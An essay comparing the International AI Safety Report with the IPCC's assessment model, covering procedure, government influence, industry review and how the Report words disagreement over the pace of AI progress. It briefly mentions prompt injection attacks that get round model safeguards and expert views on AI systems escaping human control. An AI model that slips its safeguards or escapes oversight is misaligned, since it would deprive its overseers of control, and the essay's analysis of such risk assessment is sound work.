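# The International AI Safety Report and the Climate-Panel Model of Scientific Assessment

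## The climate panel's method and how it came to AI

The International AI Safety Report ("the Report") is a series of publications summarizing research on what advanced AI can do, what harm it may cause and how people can manage the danger. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Governments called for the Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, which assesses climate research for its member governments.

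Both bodies produce scientific assessments, in which appointed experts judge what existing research shows in order to inform decision-makers. The experts do no new research. Any researcher can write a literature review, on any question, and the review may only report what each study found. An assessment is written for a client, and its experts must also judge how far to believe the studies as a whole. An expert survey collects judgments too, but it collects them separately. For example, a thousand researchers each give a probability, and the organisers publish the median. Nobody has to show the evidence behind an answer or defend it to a colleague.

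A policy recommendation requires a judgment about what is worth doing, which scientific findings alone cannot supply. An assessment can state how far the sea will probably rise if emissions continue, but whether a government should then tax coal or build sea walls depends on the costs and who bears them. The IPCC calls its work "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", and the International AI Safety Report also makes no specific policy recommendations. The separation is incomplete, however, because choosing which questions to assess already involves a judgment about what matters.

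### From commission to approved summary

The IPCC is a body of governments. Any member country of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization can join, and under the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures* the members make all major decisions in plenary sessions. Scientists write the reports, but they become involved only after governments have decided what the reports will cover.

The IPCC (2013) lays down the steps in an appendix to its principles. Governments, observer organisations and the panel's elected officers nominate people for a scoping meeting, where participants draft an outline. The governments then decide in plenary whether to go ahead with the report and, if so, agree on its scope, schedule and budget.

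Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts as potential authors. The elected officers of the relevant working group (the IPCC has three, covering physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation) select from these nominees and may add people whose publications they know. They must aim for a range of scientific views, a spread of regions, a balance of men and women, and a mixture of newcomers and experienced authors. The group should normally include at least two authors from developing countries.

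The authors write a first draft from the published literature, most of it peer-reviewed. They must include any dissenting view that has significant scientific support, along with its arguments. Outside experts then review the draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments receive this draft only for information. They comment on the second draft, alongside the experts, and each government sends a single integrated set of comments. Two to four review editors oversee each chapter, and they must not have written or reviewed the material themselves. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, their job is to make sure that every substantive comment gets proper consideration and that the text reflects genuine controversies. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website, so outsiders can see what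 each government asked for in writing and how the authors replied.

Governments "accept" the long chapters, which means that delegates regard the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through the wording. Delegates "approve" the short summary for policymakers line by line, consulting the lead authors to keep it consistent with the chapters. If inconsistencies remain, the authors may later change the chapters to match the summary, provided they list the changes in writing.

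Line-by-line approval is the oddest part of the procedure. The IPCC describes it as "word-by-word, consensus approval", according to a summary by IISD, a Canadian policy institute. It is probably what gives IPCC findings their political weight, because a government that has agreed to every sentence will find it awkward to dispute the science later. It also lets each delegation delay a sentence.

### Putting numbers on "likely"

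Readers of a summary need to know how sure its authors are, but ordinary words convey this badly. "Likely" can mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another, so the IPCC uses calibrated language, a set of terms with stated meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives the scale. "Virtually certain" means a probability of 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "unlikely" 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. Because the ranges overlap, an outcome with a 95% probability is both likely and very likely, and authors should choose the most informative wording.

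Many findings cannot be assigned a probability. For those, authors can state their level of confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", based on grades for the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement (low, medium or high). This is a qualitative judgement, so "high confidence" should not be read as a percentage. Where evidence is limited and agreement low, authors report only those two grades. They may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Each key finding must have what the note calls a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind the judgement.

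Much of the guidance concerns the failings of committees. Groups tend to converge on a view and then grow overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They also point out that authors can frame a finding to avoid false alarms or to avoid missing dangers, and that each choice emphasises different information. And they want authors to report on improbable outcomes that would cause very large damage. These practices let later readers see what the experts committed themselves to and check it, though the estimates are still judgements rather than measurements.

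### What the method won, and what it costs

The procedure's best-known product is a sentence in the physical-science summary of the IPCC's second assessment, which delegates and scientists met in Madrid to approve in November 1995. Over objections from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, they settled on the statement that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Five years earlier, the first assessment had found that the observed warming could be largely natural. Two years after the Madrid meeting, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on emissions. Nobody can show that the sentence caused the treaty, but the negotiators started from a finding that oil-exporting countries had not blocked.

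The sentence also led to an attack on the IPCC's procedure. Benjamin Santer, lead author of the chapter that supported it, revised the chapter after Madrid to incorporate comments from governments and reviewers. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz charged in the *Wall Street Journal* that the changes had corrupted peer review. The IPCC's officers replied that the rules required the revision. An assessment that involves governments this closely will always be open to such charges, whether or not they have merit.

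The UN Foundation's *Inside the IPCC* credits the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming with having "permanently changed the global conversation" on climate change, though the foundation is sympathetic to the panel and the claim is hard to test.

The most obvious drawback of the panel's method is that it is slow. Assessment reports come out every five to seven years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN fails to agree on climate science report* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* reports that, at a session in Lima, the delegation of Antigua and Barbuda said the proposed current cycle would last about six and a half years, in line with the previous two.

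Even that schedule is now in doubt. The IPCC selected authors for its seventh assessment in August 2025 and drafting is well under way, yet governments have not agreed when the reports should appear. A session in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was their sixth failure in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many countries want all three working-group reports out in time for the "global stocktake", the formal review of climate action under the Paris Agreement, which ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest in asking that the reports on impacts and on mitigation come afterwards. There is a case for waiting. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) contrasts a schedule that squeezes the work into less than three years with a "reasonable pace" over 2028 and 2029 that would not make the science fit a diplomatic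 calendar. But a delay also suits any government that would rather hold the stocktake without the reports, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart.

Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that a resumed online session on 4 December 2026 agreed a budget for 2027, just in time to avoid a funding crisis, and deferred the timeline to a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical-science working group, told *Le Figaro* that the work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions". At a session earlier in 2026, member governments generally agreed that the panel's principles and procedures had been working well, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, then postponed the review of these rules that is due every five years.

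A less visible drawback of the panel's method is that it may understate risks. *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, compares earlier projections with what happened afterwards and finds that several, including some for sea-level rise, were too low. The paper attributes this to a scientific culture that values restraint, which leads researchers to expect stronger evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one. For example, the IPCC's 2007 assessment left any future speeding-up of ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica out of its numerical range for sea-level rise, because the published models could not yet support a figure. That decision was defensible, but many readers took the range for the whole of the risk. The paper draws on a set of cases, so it makes a general bias plausible without proving one. Its argument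 is also mainly about scientists, and it is harder to tell how much line-by-line approval adds to the caution.

### Copying the panel for AI

Canada and France made the first attempt to apply the IPCC model to AI when they announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in December 2018. The United States objected, and by June 2020 the plan had become the Global Partnership on AI, a forum whose experts ran projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. The partnership did not produce regular assessments of the science.

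The idea came back after the success of ChatGPT. In October 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI counterpart to the IPCC. They wanted an independent body of experts to tell governments what AI systems could do and what was probably coming, and to leave policy to others. Both men had a financial interest in the industry. Later that month the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took up the idea, citing the IPCC as the inspiration for a "State of AI Science" report by a panel of experts whom governments would nominate.

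Sunak put this to the governments at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and they agreed to support a report chaired by Bengio. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the mandate as "to produce an evidence base to inform critical decisions" about general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The Report shared the IPCC's purpose from the start, but lacked the IPCC's procedure for binding governments to the result. The summit did not create a standing body of member states with a plenary and a vote on the text, and the writers kept full discretion over the content.

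The full editions cover what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses (malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs) and ways to manage those risks. The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor. It drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and is meant to complement broader work such as that of the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

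| Publication | Date | Experts | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim edition | May 2024 | 75 | AI summit in Seoul |
| First full edition | January 2025 | 96 | AI summit in Paris |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | – | Capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | – | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | over 100 | AI summit in India |

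Counts of the report's contributors are approximate. The usual figure for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), is 96. The British science ministry's web page, DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), gives a round figure of 100, including the nominees of 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations.

At about one full edition a year, five or six would fit into one IPCC cycle, but Bengio considers even a year too long a gap. In the foreword to the first Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), he wrote that the short publications between editions are needed because significant changes in AI can take months and sometimes weeks. According to the 2026 edition, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete had grown within a year from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes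 to those that take about half an hour.

No third Key Update had appeared by June 2026, judging by *Second key update* (2025), a page that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources revised that month. All three main editions came out shortly before a summit, and the next summit is on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. If the pattern holds, a third full edition would appear in the first half of that year.

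## Who writes the Report and how far governments shape it

The UK government published the rules for making the Report in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) that February and named the IPCC as an inspiration. But the rules give Bengio, as Chair, most of the powers that the IPCC reserves for a plenary of governments. He has the final decision on what the Report covers, who writes it and how it is worded.

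### From first draft to final text

Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, who in 2026 included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan. A Secretariat handles recruitment and advises him on whom to pick. For the 2026 edition, nine of its 14 named staff worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the other five at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.

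According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists next read early drafts. The writers, who number more than 30, then assemble a full draft, which goes to the senior advisers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to the Expert Advisory Panel ("the Panel"), whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. Afterwards the writers and Bengio review the comments and adopt those they consider appropriate.

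According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one Panel member for that edition. Under the rules, the Panel meets at least twice for each report, and Bengio chairs the meetings. If members disagree about the text, Bengio and the Secretariat look for a version everyone can accept. If they can't find one, Bengio decides. Members who still object to the near-final draft can ask for their objection to appear in a footnote or an appendix, a right the rules give to nobody else.

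The short Key Updates seem to get a lighter review. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) thank only three named people for comments on the substance, and no companies or civil society organisations.

The rules are out of date by their own terms. They apply only to the interim edition and the full edition that followed it, and they call for a review and an update before any further report. The government's web page for the rules records one change since February 2024, a new list of Panel members in July 2025, and no revised text seems to be public. The Report's process now includes people the rules do not provide for, such as company reviewers and specialists who read early drafts. The 2026 edition describes its own process in only a few lines and does not explain how the Chair settles disputes.

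The lack of published review comments matters more. The rules call for a process that is "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality, but they do not require anyone to publish comments, and no collection of them appears to be public. The IPCC publishes the review comments on its own reports, along with the replies. Readers of the AI Safety Report can find out who the reviewers were, and sometimes that a Panel member remained unhappy, but not what other reviewers asked for or whether they got it.

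### Commissioning, nominating, commenting and approving

Governments can influence an assessment by commissioning and paying for it, nominating the people who work on it, commenting on drafts and approving the text. In the IPCC they do all of these. Tony Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they also set the IPCC's rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest.

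| Kind of influence | IPCC | The Report |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning and paying | Member governments jointly decide on each report and its budget | Governments at Bletchley backed the Report; Britain commissioned it and hosts the Secretariat |
| Nominating people | Governments nominate authors, and elected officers choose among them | Governments nominate Panel members, who review; the Chair chooses the writers |
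| Commenting on drafts | Governments comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes comments and replies | Panel members comment; their comments do not appear to be public |
| Approving the text | Delegates approve the summary line by line | No government approves any text |

The difference in the last row matters most. A government that dislikes a finding in the Report can have its nominee object, but it cannot delay publication. It also has not agreed to the findings, so it can disown them later without awkwardness.

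The Report also differs from the IPCC in how it is commissioned. It has one main sponsor, while the IPCC has 195 member governments, none of which owns the result alone. The rules contain nothing about money. In January 2025 the UK government promised to provide the Secretariat until a long-term international home was agreed, and a year later it was still providing it.

Accounts differ on where the rules came from. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the British government "unilaterally established the procedures". The government says the Chair and the Panel agreed them. Both could be true if Britain wrote the rules and the Chair and the Panel then accepted them.

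### Testing the claim of no influence

The British government says on its web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This cannot be literally true, because the government also mentions there that industry gave valuable input and that the writers included feedback where needed. Presumably it meant that no ministry or company could dictate or block a sentence.

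The evidence for that narrower claim is good. Bengio makes the final decisions under the rules, each main edition states that the writers had "full discretion" over the content, and in 2026 the Panel gave "technical feedback only". In his foreword to the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the British government had agreed to complete independence for the scientists. A government that broke that agreement would risk a public break with one of the best-known researchers in the field. But this independence depends on an agreement with the sponsor, and the sponsor's successors could decline to renew it.

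The Secretariat's role is harder to reconcile with the government's statement. Its staff collate the Panel's comments, coordinate the edits that follow and advise Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers. Condensing comments from some 30 reviewers gives the staff a say in which comments the writers take seriously. Most of these staff work for an institute inside the British science ministry, whose chief scientific adviser represents Britain on the Panel. The institute also has a stake in the report. Its *Fourth progress report*, published when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, lists the interim edition among its products. That edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), credits the institute for comments in its acknowledgements, so the institute was a reviewer as well as the host.

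No named critic seems to have accused the Secretariat of steering the text. Pouget and colleagues come closest in their comparison of possible future hosts. They rate a network of national AI safety institutes only "mixed" on independence, because the institutes depend on government funding and are open to political influence. They also say that the British institute's expertise significantly benefits the Report and that the UN would struggle to match it.

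*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test for a different body, the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the UN Panel"). It calls for a "clear firewall" between that panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with a policy mandate. The Report's rules contain no such firewall, and they come close to ruling one out because they give the Report's own Secretariat the job of coordinating edits.

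Many of the Panel's members are serving officials. The government's July 2025 list includes a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce, France's national coordinator for AI and the director general for EU and foreign relations at Türkiye's industry ministry. Others, such as the nominees of Brazil, Chile and India, are professors. Members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. The Panel clearly gives governments a way to express their views, and without links to ministries it would do little to win governments over. But it can only give advice, which the Chair can reject.

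Crown copyright and the ministers' forewords matter less. The British state owns the copyright, but it publishes the Report under a licence that lets anyone copy it, so it could hardly suppress an edition after publication. Each main edition carries a foreword from a British minister and from a minister of the country hosting the next summit (South Korea, France and then India). The forewords do not change any findings, though they may affect how outsiders see the Report. Ali calls the 2025 edition a "U.K. government report" in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, a news item from a university whose own researchers contributed to the Report.

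The rules support the claim that no government controls the text. Outsiders would have to read the comments to check whether governments influenced it in smaller ways.

### Companies as reviewers and as sources

In a note at the end of the interim edition, Bengio wrote that he had excluded private-sector input "to avoid conflicts of interest". The exclusion was not complete, because governments choose their own nominees and Japan had chosen Hiroaki Kitano, an executive at Sony. In the same note, Bengio now invited companies to submit evidence, because they had driven the recent advances in AI and were also doing research on risk that the Report cites.

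Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The 2026 edition lists 18 companies, with OpenAI added and Zhipu no longer included. Its separate list of civil society reviewers includes Nasscom, the trade association of India's software industry.

Companies probably influence the Report more through their data than through reviewing, because the writers can ignore a comment more easily than they can ignore data. For example, the second Key Update reports that prompt injection attacks, which use specially written inputs to get round a model's safeguards, had been succeeding slightly less often. That finding rests on figures that AI developers reported about their own models. Tucker and colleagues object that the UN Panel also relied on developers' measurements, after warning about developers assessing their own systems.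 The Report at least marks company research with an asterisk in its references. Refusing such data altogether would be worse, because much of what anyone knows about the most advanced systems comes from the firms that build them.

The Report's rules call for transparency about individual contributors' interests, but the contributor lists in the main editions give only affiliations and, in a few cases, a later job, such as one adviser's move to Meta. The IPCC requires individuals to disclose their interests, and a standing committee reviews the disclosures in confidence.

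### Who narrowed the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition focuses more narrowly on "emerging risks". It drops the 2025 edition's sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research. Yet in May 2024 Bengio had said he wanted the next report to cover the environment and the global AI divide in more detail.

Bengio and colleagues say the Report focuses on the frontier because uncertainty is high there, which makes careful analysis especially useful, and because the declaration governments issued at Bletchley had singled out frontier risks. They add that other assessments, including the UN Panel's, could deal with the broader concerns.

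The last of these reasons depended on the UN Panel, which did not yet have a track record. It first met in March 2026, a month after the edition came out, with Bengio as one of its two co-chairs. When its preliminary report appeared that summer, Tucker and colleagues complained that it emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth. If they are right, some of the subjects that the Report dropped still get little coverage elsewhere.

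The word "emerging" also does not clearly account for what the 2026 edition kept and dropped. It kept scams, fake intimate images and effects on jobs, although criminals can produce the first two with widely available tools. There may be a good argument for keeping these and dropping privacy, but the edition does not give it.

Formally, Bengio decided on the change. He writes that it followed "extensive consultation" but does not name the people he consulted. Governments may have influenced it, since he credited the Panel with "initially shaping" the scope of the interim edition. In the IPCC, governments settle the outline in plenary, so readers know who is responsible for it.

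Published objections to the narrowing are hard to find. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) noted without criticism that the new edition only touches on bias, which the previous one covered at more length. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw stressed inclusion and fair access to computing power and data in his foreword. He also wrote that the edition reviews the concentration of power, though it has no separate section on the subject.

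### The Carnegie argument for two bodies

Pouget and colleagues had argued in 2024 that a report on advanced AI should stay narrow and leave other subjects to a different body. Their argument grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment held with Oxford researchers, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. An assessment leads to joint action only if governments accept its findings as a legitimate basis for acting. Scientific rigour does not achieve this alone.
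2. Governments are more likely to accept findings that their officials helped to draft, on subjects they care about. For many countries, including China and France, those subjects include the benefits of AI.
3. Involving officials slows the work and can dilute the findings, above all where the evidence is uncertain. Covering more subjects gives governments more to disagree about.
4. Advanced AI changes so fast that an assessment of its risks must appear at least once a year. It must also draw on company data and on research that has not gone through peer review, which takes independent scientists with technical depth.
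5. A single body would therefore have to be both slow and fast, and both close to governments and independent of them.

The paper concludes that there should be two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments deeply involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would continue to write a narrow one every year, but in a permanent international home, and governments would do little more than endorse its list of questions. One of the paper's authors, Kwan Yee Ng, was already one of the Report's writers, and Claire Dennis, who shares first authorship of the paper, had joined the Report's Secretariat by the time of the 2025 edition.

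The IPCC's timetable supports the claim about speed, but the evidence for dilution is weaker. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC made its predictions too optimistic to reach a compromise, but Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues attributed much of the panel's caution to scientists themselves.

The paper also gives two exceptions to the link between involvement and acceptance. The British government alone commissioned the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, yet the UN drew on it. Governments review but do not approve the drafts of the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, and General Assembly resolutions give the results legitimacy. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the committee's arrangement would work for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. They may be right, but the example shows that governments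 can lend their authority to a text without negotiating it.

Even if the premises are all true, they imply a trade-off rather than an impossibility, and a body could settle for some of each. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), which shares a co-author with the Carnegie paper, proposes a council that could revise a report's wording, add dissenting footnotes and approve the text by a two-thirds vote. No single government could then block a sentence, although the council would still need time to negotiate.

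The UN did not adopt its half of the plan. According to Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the UN Panel, and richer countries fiercely opposed this during the negotiations. The UN Panel therefore works at a distance from governments, much as the Report does. Scientists lead both assessments, and governments do not negotiate the findings of either one. The plan had included that negotiation so that governments would accept the findings.

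## How the Report states agreement and disagreement

Governments do not negotiate the Report's wording, so any consensus in it has to come from its experts. "Consensus" can mean at least three things here: shared belief, a shared description, in which experts with opposing views accept the same account of their disagreement, or non-objection to the text. A reviewer may believe little of the text and still not object, out of fatigue or politeness.

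The Report mostly claims to offer a shared description. In the interim edition, Bengio offered a snapshot of "scientific understanding and consensus, or lack thereof". The contributors wrote in that edition, and again in January 2025, that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text "does not represent the views of the Chair" or of any individual writer or adviser. Taken literally, this means nobody vouches for the whole text as their own opinion. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues softened the phrase to "does not necessarily represent".

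In their joint foreword to the 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues, the French and British ministers, Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle, acknowledged that experts still disagreed about where AI was heading, then immediately wrote of an effort to "drive global scientific consensus".

The Report does claim shared belief on some points, mainly about the present. According to Bengio, most experts agreed in 2024 that AI could write short computer programs and solve textbook science problems, and that it could not reliably avoid false statements. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues ends by claiming "a high degree of convergence" on its core findings: AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown, and techniques for managing risk are getting better but remain insufficient. They don't say how many agreed. In the same paragraph, they write that contributors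 disagree about how adequate current safeguards will prove. The two statements are compatible if "insufficient" describes today's techniques and "adequate" is a guess about the future, but they don't explain this.

### Two notes from Ireland

The Report has a procedure for only one kind of consensus, non-objection. The procedure is to look for wording that the whole Panel accepts, and members who still object have the right to a printed note. Of the 32 members, only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, left any notes on the interim edition, and Bengio printed his two near the end.

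In one note, Seoighe called the general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future as open, but worried that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the Report's effect on policymakers. In the other, he asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and that they cover regulation as well as technical fixes. He also wanted them to discuss human-rights assessments by developers before they build and deploy a system, and called the absence of these assessments from the Report a "significant omission".

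Both notes concern tone and scope, and neither disputes a finding. They therefore give no information about the "major" questions on which the contributors said they disagreed. Readers cannot tell which of the 75 experts expected rapid progress, or which thought fears of losing control of AI were fanciful.

The tables of contents in the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section for differing views, which suggests that no Panel member insisted on one. Seoighe was still on the Panel in January 2025, and perhaps the writers had compromised with him on tone. In that edition's key findings, Bengio and colleagues warned that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism" and added that "AI does not happen to us".

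### The pace of progress in three editions

How fast AI will improve affects almost every risk that the Report covers. In the interim edition, Bengio wrote that experts "variously support the possibility of" slow, rapid or extremely rapid advances. This is a claim about opinion, so it would be false if no serious researcher expected slow progress, but no actual rate of progress could refute it. Bengio also explained what the experts disagreed about. Some thought that developers could get most of the way to human-level performance by training models with ever more data and computing power. Others thought that such models lacked basic abilities, such as reasoning about causes, and would need unpredictable breakthroughs. This shared description of the disagreement is useful because it tells readers what evidence to watch for.

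By January 2025, the key finding by Bengio and colleagues no longer mentioned experts. It said that further advances "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid", which is a claim about AI progress rather than about expert opinion. Read strictly, it would rule out only a halt or a reversal. Bengio went further in a note under his own name, which he added after the writing period had closed. OpenAI had just announced test results for a model called o3, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio and many other experts had thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that the pace "may remain high or even accelerate". That is probably the most informative sentence about pace in that edition, but it gives only Bengio's own view.

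In 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 could "slow or plateau", continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically". The 2025 wording had not allowed for a plateau, so the new range is wider and excludes little except AI getting worse. They also reported "little expert consensus" on which course was most likely.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The editions make definite claims about whether current systems pose this risk, which a single real case would have refuted, but almost none about future systems. In 2024 Bengio reported "broad consensus" that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose the risk, and both later editions make the same judgement about the systems of their time.

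As for future systems, he wrote that some experts found loss-of-control scenarios implausible, others found them likely, and others saw a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because it was so severe. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues kept these camps but changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood". Their 2026 summary no longer has a separate camp for experts who consider loss of control likely. It describes experts as finding loss of control either implausible or likely enough to merit attention given its severity, which, like the earlier two versions, does not rule out any outcome.

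The 2025 edition does contain one statement that seems testable. Bengio and colleagues wrote that unless progress was extremely rapid, AI was "unlikely" to develop the necessary capabilities within the next several years. If those capabilities arrived early after progress that was only rapid, that would count against the statement. But they didn't define the difference between "rapid" and "extremely rapid", and anyone who saw the capabilities arrive early would probably call the progress extremely rapid.

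### A range wide enough for everyone

All this can easily seem bland, and that is a serious criticism. Ministers have to decide whether to pay for retraining, expand the electricity grid or require licences for new models, and the right choice depends on how fast AI improves. If they are told that progress could do anything from levelling off to accelerating dramatically, they can keep whatever plan they already had.

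Such a wide range also makes it hard to show that its writers were wrong. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that developments since the previous edition had "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" in it. The previous edition had allowed for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress, so it is hard to imagine developments that would have been inconsistent with it. The writers can't blame the wide range on a veto, because nobody on the Panel has one.

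Seoighe, the only dissenter on record, complained that the Report was too gloomy, not that it was vague. In the Report itself, Bengio came closest to a criticism of vagueness when he wrote in 2024 that he expected the next edition to give "more nuanced and concise assessments of the state of the science" and, in some cases, to be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were.

The obvious defence of the wide range is that the field is divided, and an honest summary couldn't narrow it without siding with one camp before the evidence had settled anything. A wide range can also help with planning even if it rules out no outcomes, since it makes a policy that works only if progress is slow a bad bet. Bengio and colleagues draw that conclusion when they call contingency planning across several scenarios "essential".

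This is a persuasive reason to report a wide range of views, but it does not excuse leaving out how widely each view is held. "Some experts" could mean three people or three hundred. Bengio gave such an indication in the interim edition when he called the prospect of a dramatic fall in demand for human labour "relatively fringe" among economists, but there was no similar indication for views on the pace of progress.

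### The forecasts and scenarios of 2026

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues tried to be more specific by drawing on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts. In one of its studies, experts gave AI a 50% chance of solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and the same chance of solving 75% by 2030. The median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

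The edition also cites a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a talent for prediction, gave it 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

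The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) contributed four scenarios for 2030, each with a parallel from the history of technology.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Serve as useful assistants that can use a computer and correct some of their own errors | Discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
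| Progress continues | Complete many professional tasks on a computer that take a person a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks, though mostly not in physical ones | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues present all four scenarios as plausible and give none a probability. But the scenarios depend largely on technical and economic facts, such as whether larger training runs stop yielding worthwhile gains, and informed people can estimate probabilities for those. Omitting probabilities would make sense if the outcome depended mainly on what governments chose to do. The scenarios make the range of outcomes easier to picture but do not narrow it.

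The forecasts are a better response to the criticism, because anyone can check their accuracy later. But most of them concern narrow matters, such as a mathematics test and electricity use, and the Report cites them without endorsing them. The estimates of 20% and 8% come closest to what a minister would want to know. They also suggest that the disagreement is smaller than phrases like "slow to extremely rapid" imply, since both groups thought the acceleration was unlikely but not negligible.

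### "Likely" without a scale

The Report also uses words such as "likely", but unlike the IPCC it seems to attach no probability ranges to them. When Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", readers cannot tell what probability they mean. On disputed questions they often describe the division of opinion with phrases such as "some experts" and "most experts". Later events can show that an IPCC author was wrong to call an outcome likely, but they hardly test a statement that some experts call it likely, which can be true whether or not the outcome occurs.

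The IPCC's ranges might not have helped much on the pace of progress, though, because IPCC authors would probably have found the evidence too limited and the agreement too low to use them. The Report also grades its evidence roughly. Bengio and colleagues describe "robust empirical evidence" for some harms, including those from AI-generated media, and say the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

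The Report would probably gain more from the IPCC's traceable accounts. In the chapter on capabilities by 2030, the summary box gives 125-fold as the feasible growth in computing power for the largest training runs. The main text treats the existing trend of about fivefold growth a year as feasible until around 2030, which it calculates would lead to roughly 3,000-fold growth. The figures differ by two years of growth, possibly because they start from different dates, but readers have to guess the reason.

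### Whether another body should form the consensus

Rishi Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI policy has a good way of summarising evidence but no real way of forming a consensus. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write all three main editions of the Report. By consensus he means a belief that experts generally share, based on rigorous evidence built up over time.

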